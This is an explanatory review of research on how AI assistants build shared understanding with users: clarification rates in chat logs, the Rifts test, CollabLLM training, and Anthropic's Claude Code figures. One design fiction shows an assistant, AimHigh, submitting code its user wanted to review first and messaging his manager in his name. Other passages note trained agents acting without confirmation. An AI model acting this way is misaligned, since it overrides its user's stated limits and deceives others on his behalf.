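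*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* objects that an AI builds a statistical model of what people will do, while people attribute mental states to the AI that it doesn't have. The paper asks only that both sides adapt, and says that pretending the AI has a theory of mind may get in the way. Its main evidence is the cooking game, in which the theory-of-mind module didn't raise scores and teams with two-way messages did worse than teams that sent no messages.

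This evidence is weak. Nobody told the players that one of the agents had a theory of mind, so the game didn't test what happens when someone falsely claims that it does. Scores may have been low with messages because of time pressure and the awkward buttons. The experiments on people's beliefs support the worry better. Losing players credited WordBot with a memory it didn't have, and some students accepted a false account of their own personality because they thought an AI had written it. A company that advertises an AI's understanding of people could make such mistakes more common.

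Part of the disagreement is over what "theory of mind" means. The paper accepts that a system that tracks beliefs and predicts behaviour could have a theory of mind "in a narrow technical sense", and designers need little more than that. They can leave open whether the AI truly understands anyone, but they need to know whether it adapts better when it tracks a user's beliefs than when it tracks only what the user does.

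An assistant may often not need to represent what a user believes about it. For example, it can learn that someone likes short answers without representing why. But opposite beliefs can produce the same behaviour. A user who stops asking questions may have understood everything, or may have decided that this AI never gives a useful reply. Carrying on as before works only for the first user. The assistant can ask which it is, but only if its model of the user includes the possibility that they have given up on it.

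In *The Need for a Common Ground*, Pafla, Hancock and colleagues (2024) reject an assumption common on both sides, that mental states already exist for an observer to discover. They argue that people work out together what counts as a thing, a belief or an intention, and that a theory of mind between people and AI should likewise emerge as they negotiate what their words refer to. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment. It suits tangrams well, since nothing makes a figure really an anchor or a jumper. But two players who agreed that WordBot remembered their last game would both be wrong, so the argument suits WordBot's memory less well.

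An AI with an accurate model of its user may still not do what the user wants. In another of the design fictions, a programmer called Stuart leaves for a doctor's appointment and asks his AI assistant, AimHigh, to finish some code and answer his messages. AimHigh can predict how he would write the code, and he has told it that he wants to review its work before using it. The code is due that day and Stuart is late back, so AimHigh submits it without his review. It then messages his manager in his name to say that he has finished, and she congratulates him.

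## Do assistants check understanding with their users, and can they be trained to?

AimHigh knew that Stuart wanted to review the code and that it was due that day. It could have sent him a one-line message asking which mattered more. Researchers have studied how often real assistants ask such questions, first by having models continue recorded conversations between people, and later by examining logs of ordinary use.

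### Labelling what each message does

Researchers count attempts to build common ground by labelling messages with grounding acts, which describe what a message does for the parties' understanding. The table gives the main acts used in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), with invented examples about a request for a speech for Priya's leaving party.

| Act | What it does | Example |
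|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Checks what the other party meant | "Do you mean Priya in accounts?" |
| Follow-up | Builds on what the other party said | "Can you add a joke?" |
| Acknowledgement | Shows understanding | "Sure, a speech for Priya." |
| Over-response | Gives more than the request called for | A speech, a seating plan and a list of gifts |
| Repair | Corrects the other party's misunderstanding | "No, she's changing jobs, not retiring." |
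| Reformulation | Makes the same request in other words | "Please write a farewell speech for Priya." |
| Restart | Begins again in a new session | The same request in a new chat |

Clarifications and follow-ups can be hard to tell apart. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) pass on a test: put "OK" in front of the question. A follow-up such as "OK, can you add a joke?" sounds natural, but a clarification such as "OK, do you mean Priya in accounts?" sounds odd, because "OK" suggests that the speaker has already understood.

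The study used 300 conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own version of the next message. Its messages contained 77.5% fewer clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements than the human messages. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of the supporters' messages asked a follow-up question, compared with 11% of GPT-3.5's. About 3% of the supporters' messages asked for clarification, and none of GPT-3.5's did.

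An assistant also has to ask at the right moments. Prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-ups to 42% of messages, well above the human rate, but the few clarifying questions it asked still didn't come where people asked theirs.

### What the logs show

The 2025 study covered real conversations from the WildChat and Bing Chat collections, in which people talked with OpenAI's models. Shaikh and colleagues compared these with conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human annotators reasonably well.

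| Share of turns | Users of an AI | AI assistant | Users of a human assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Repair | 18% | – | 3% | – |
| Reformulation | 5% | – | 4% | – |
| Over-response | 0% | 45% | – | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that the models clarified only a third as often as the people using them. The human assistants clarified no more often than the models did, though they may have had less need to, because the tasks differed.

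Follow-up questions are better evidence that the models leave checking understanding to the user. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The high rate of repair also suggests that the models often guessed wrong. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions restarted a session from the previous half hour.

Trouble early in a conversation predicted more trouble. A WildChat user had a 12% chance of repairing or rephrasing something at the first turn, and a 30% chance on a later turn if they had done so on the turn before. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%.

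The increase after an early failure may be smaller than it looks, because it is measured against the first turn, when users have had little to correct. Across all user turns, repairs and reformulations together made up about 23%. Signs of success also came in runs, which suggests that some requests are easier than others. An early misunderstanding could well cause later ones, but these figures can't separate that effect from the difficulty of the request.

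Shaikh and colleagues also trained a small model to predict trouble from the user's message alone. They used its most confident correct predictions to build Rifts, a test of 1,740 real prompts. Some prompts, such as "I need to remove a heart", call for a question, and others don't. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. The models correctly refrained from asking on 96% of the prompts that needed no question, but responded correctly to only 2% of the rest.

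Some of the answer key is debatable. It marks "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but a list of common causes would answer that quite well. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when a version of the predictor determined when it should ask. That partly reflects the design of the test, since the same kind of predictor had selected the prompts.

### One request, two paths

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how guessing can go wrong. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One model guesses the details, and its code also converts everything to lower case, removes the punctuation and drops common words like "the". The user wanted none of this, and the code is still wrong after a round of corrections. Another model first asks how to split the text and how to handle errors, and its code passes every test.

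The number of turns depends on how the user finds the mistakes. We assume one question settles everything, and we count each message as a turn.

| What happens | Turns if the model guesses | Turns if it asks |
|---|---|---|
| The guess is right | 2 | 4 |
| The guess is wrong and the user lists all three mistakes | 4 | 4 |
| The guess is wrong and the user finds one mistake at a time | 8 | 4 |

If the guess is right with probability p, and a wrong guess takes k rounds of correction, then

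average turns when guessing = 2 + 2k(1 − p)

Asking always takes four turns, so it saves turns only when k(1 − p) is more than 1, where p is the probability that the guess is right and k is the number of rounds needed to correct a wrong guess. If correction takes three rounds, asking saves turns only when the guess is wrong more than a third of the time. If one round is always enough, asking never saves turns.

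The number of turns isn't all that matters, though. A page of code takes longer to read than a question, and a user may not notice that the code drops common words until something else breaks. Some mistakes can't be corrected at all. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). Under the spec, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

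### Why training may discourage questions

Companies commonly train assistants on comparisons between two replies to the same message. A person or another model picks the better reply, and training makes similar replies more likely. The judge can see the benefit of a full answer immediately, but the benefit of a question comes later in the conversation, after the part the judge sees.

Wu and colleagues scored the two replies to the coding request in several ways. A model used to rate helpfulness gave the guess a higher score because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, since the guess was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher than the guess only when the score included the next few turns.

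Some evidence suggests that the training data discourages questions too. In UltraFeedback, a public collection of such comparisons, Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on this data, and the timing of its grounding acts matched people's less as training went on.

The trained Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions than before, but it asked more clarifying questions and gave more acknowledgements. The training seems to have had a more consistent effect on when the model checked understanding than on how often.

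### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

The obvious remedy is to judge a reply by how the conversation turns out. Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, scores a whole conversation as

R = S + E − min(λ × length, 1)

where S measures how good the final result is and E is a model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The last term is a penalty for length, and λ sets how severe it is. To score one reply, the method simulates several ways the conversation could continue and averages R over them. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with instructions that include the user's goal.

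Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and one of the trained versions, all in conversations with simulated users.

| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an article (similarity to the target text, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding (programs that passed the tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
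| Maths (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The maths conversations also became about 30% shorter. In another study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three models. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than the others and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model. Everyone had to take at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show whether questions lead to fewer turns.

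The trained model also asked for clarification too often. On a set of reading questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. If asking unnecessarily is as bad as failing to ask when needed, the training helps only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous. Rewarding engagement may be part of the problem, because a pointless clarifying question can make a conversation look more interactive.

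One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. An assistant that asks more questions won't help users much if it doesn't keep track of the answers.

### Practising on users who always know what they want

Training can take a huge number of conversations, so researchers use simulated users, which can be simple. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user is a language model given an ambiguous question and a note of its intended meaning. It answers each clarifying question in one sentence, using only the background provided, or replies that the question is irrelevant.

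Real users may not have decided what they want, or may stop answering. People who worked with GPT-4.1 on puzzles asked it fewer questions over time, and people could also lose patience with an assistant's questions. There is no reason to expect a simulated user to lose patience unless someone programs it to.

The quality of the simulated user can greatly affect how often a trained assistant asks for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how useful the information in the answer is. With GPT-4o as the user, the trained model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests. With a small version of Qwen2.5 as the user, it asked about only 46%. The small Qwen probably gave answers that didn't fit the goal it was given, so even good questions earned little reward. A medium-sized Qwen worked almost as well as GPT-4o, which suggests that the simulated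 user has to be consistent but not especially capable.

Logs of real conversations could make simulated users more lifelike, but they usually don't record why people wrote what they did. *MIMESIS* (2026) therefore also trains its simulated users on conversations in which people reported why they wrote each message and how they reacted to the replies. This might help a simulated user behave like someone who is confused or has given up.

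*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents for people who describe their needs incompletely, often those with the least technical experience. After training, some agents acted without asking for confirmation, which could harm these users. All the users were simulated. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) focuses more on the effect on real people, and notes that an earlier study tested a similar method with only five people.

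### Teaching models to use what the two already share

Once an assistant has checked what a user means, it can say less, as tangram players do after agreeing on "the ice skater". In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used 2,000 television scripts to train two small models to shorten repeated mentions. When a character mentioned something again, the training favoured the script's shorter wording over a repeat of the full description. For first mentions, it favoured the full wording, so that the models wouldn't use a short name before giving the full description. The models also learned to put a marker before repeated mentions.

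Hua and colleagues tested the models with a reference game that used words instead of pictures. A speaker had to describe one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming it, and each object came up six times. With repetition, the trained Gemma's descriptions shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama's by 14%. Neither model became briefer without the training, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't either.

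People shortened their descriptions to 17 characters. That figure excludes about a third of the participants, whose wording kept changing, apparently because many had misunderstood the instructions. The trained models' only listener was GPT-4o-mini, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would understand them. The training also doesn't teach a model to return to a fuller description when the listener is confused.

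Vaduguru and colleagues, who trained Gemma to shorten its descriptions of pictures, did test their model with people. During training, the model wrote four descriptions of each picture, and a second model guessed the picture from each one. The training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess over longer ones and ones that led to a wrong guess.

Both parts of this reward were necessary. With a reward for success alone, the descriptions became 7% longer over a game. With a reward for brevity alone, a simulated listener did little better than chance. People also responded faster to the model trained on both than to the one trained only on success.

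In this game, the listener's choice immediately shows whether a description worked. An ordinary user may misunderstand and never find out, so success is much harder to reward. Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that a model could succeed quickly by withholding information, for example by recommending a product without mentioning its faults. Their listeners could only click on a picture, so the model didn't learn to ask or answer questions.

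### When the user is wrong about the facts

A user can state a request clearly and still be mistaken about the situation. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap between what the user believes and what is true "epistemic divergence". In one of its examples, a home cook is making Chinese hot pot and can't get sesame paste to dissolve in boiling water. The cook thinks the paste works like instant miso, and an assistant that asked "how much paste do you want to dissolve?" wouldn't address that mistake.

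Ruan and colleagues describe the ideal assistant as choosing the belief that maximises

log P(actions | belief) + log P(belief)

given what the user can see and wants to achieve. The first term is higher when the belief explains what the user has done, and the second when the belief is a common one. The cook keeps stirring and turning up the heat, which makes sense for someone who thinks that the paste is a soup base. It is also an easy mistake for anyone used to miso.

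InternLM-3, a small model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained that the paste is for a dipping sauce. InternLM-3's answer followed the request more closely, but GPT-5's was more useful.

Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models on 390 cases like this, about software, teaching, cultural differences and personal preferences. Each model had to identify the user's belief, describe the user and solve the problem. Another language model graded the answers out of 100. Telling models the user's true belief and background improved their solutions, while information about a different user made them worse. The researchers take this as evidence that understanding the user causes success. The results show that models can use such information, but almost any misleading information would probably do harm.

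They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for identifying the belief (25%), describing the user (25%), solving the problem (40%) and using the right format (10%). With ten turns of the user's earlier actions as input, the model's solution scores rose by 2 to 6 points in all four areas. Without those turns, its score on cultural cases fell from 24 to 14. Its descriptions of the user got worse in three of the four areas, even with the ten turns.

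Unlike most story tests, the training rewards a model for solving the user's problem as well as for naming the belief. But the model is still a passive observer, because it reads a finished record written by another language model and can't ask the cook what the paste is for. It also never has to consider that the mistake may be its own, because the user's belief is always the mistaken one in the answer key.

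### What the companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

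When the agent stopped, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and asked for approval before acting in 11%. AimHigh should have stopped for approval before submitting Stuart's code.

These figures suggest that, at least in this product, models no longer just answer whatever they are asked. They can't be compared directly with the 2% in the earlier chat logs, because a programming agent does longer and riskier work. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect how often it asks. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories.

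OpenAI has also tried to reduce the need for questions. *I tried ChatGPT after OpenAI's quiet GPT-5.5 update* (Barlow, 2026) describes a June change meant to help ChatGPT work out what users mean, not just what they type. If the change works, it will raise p, the chance in the turn-counting formula that a guess is right, and everyday requests will need fewer questions. But if the model usually guesses right, users may also have less reason to check for wrong guesses.

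Claude Code's users did some checking. Newer users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also more often let it act without approving each step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions may have happened where the agent should have asked first. To find out, researchers would have to check what the agent could have known at that point and whether the user could have answered.
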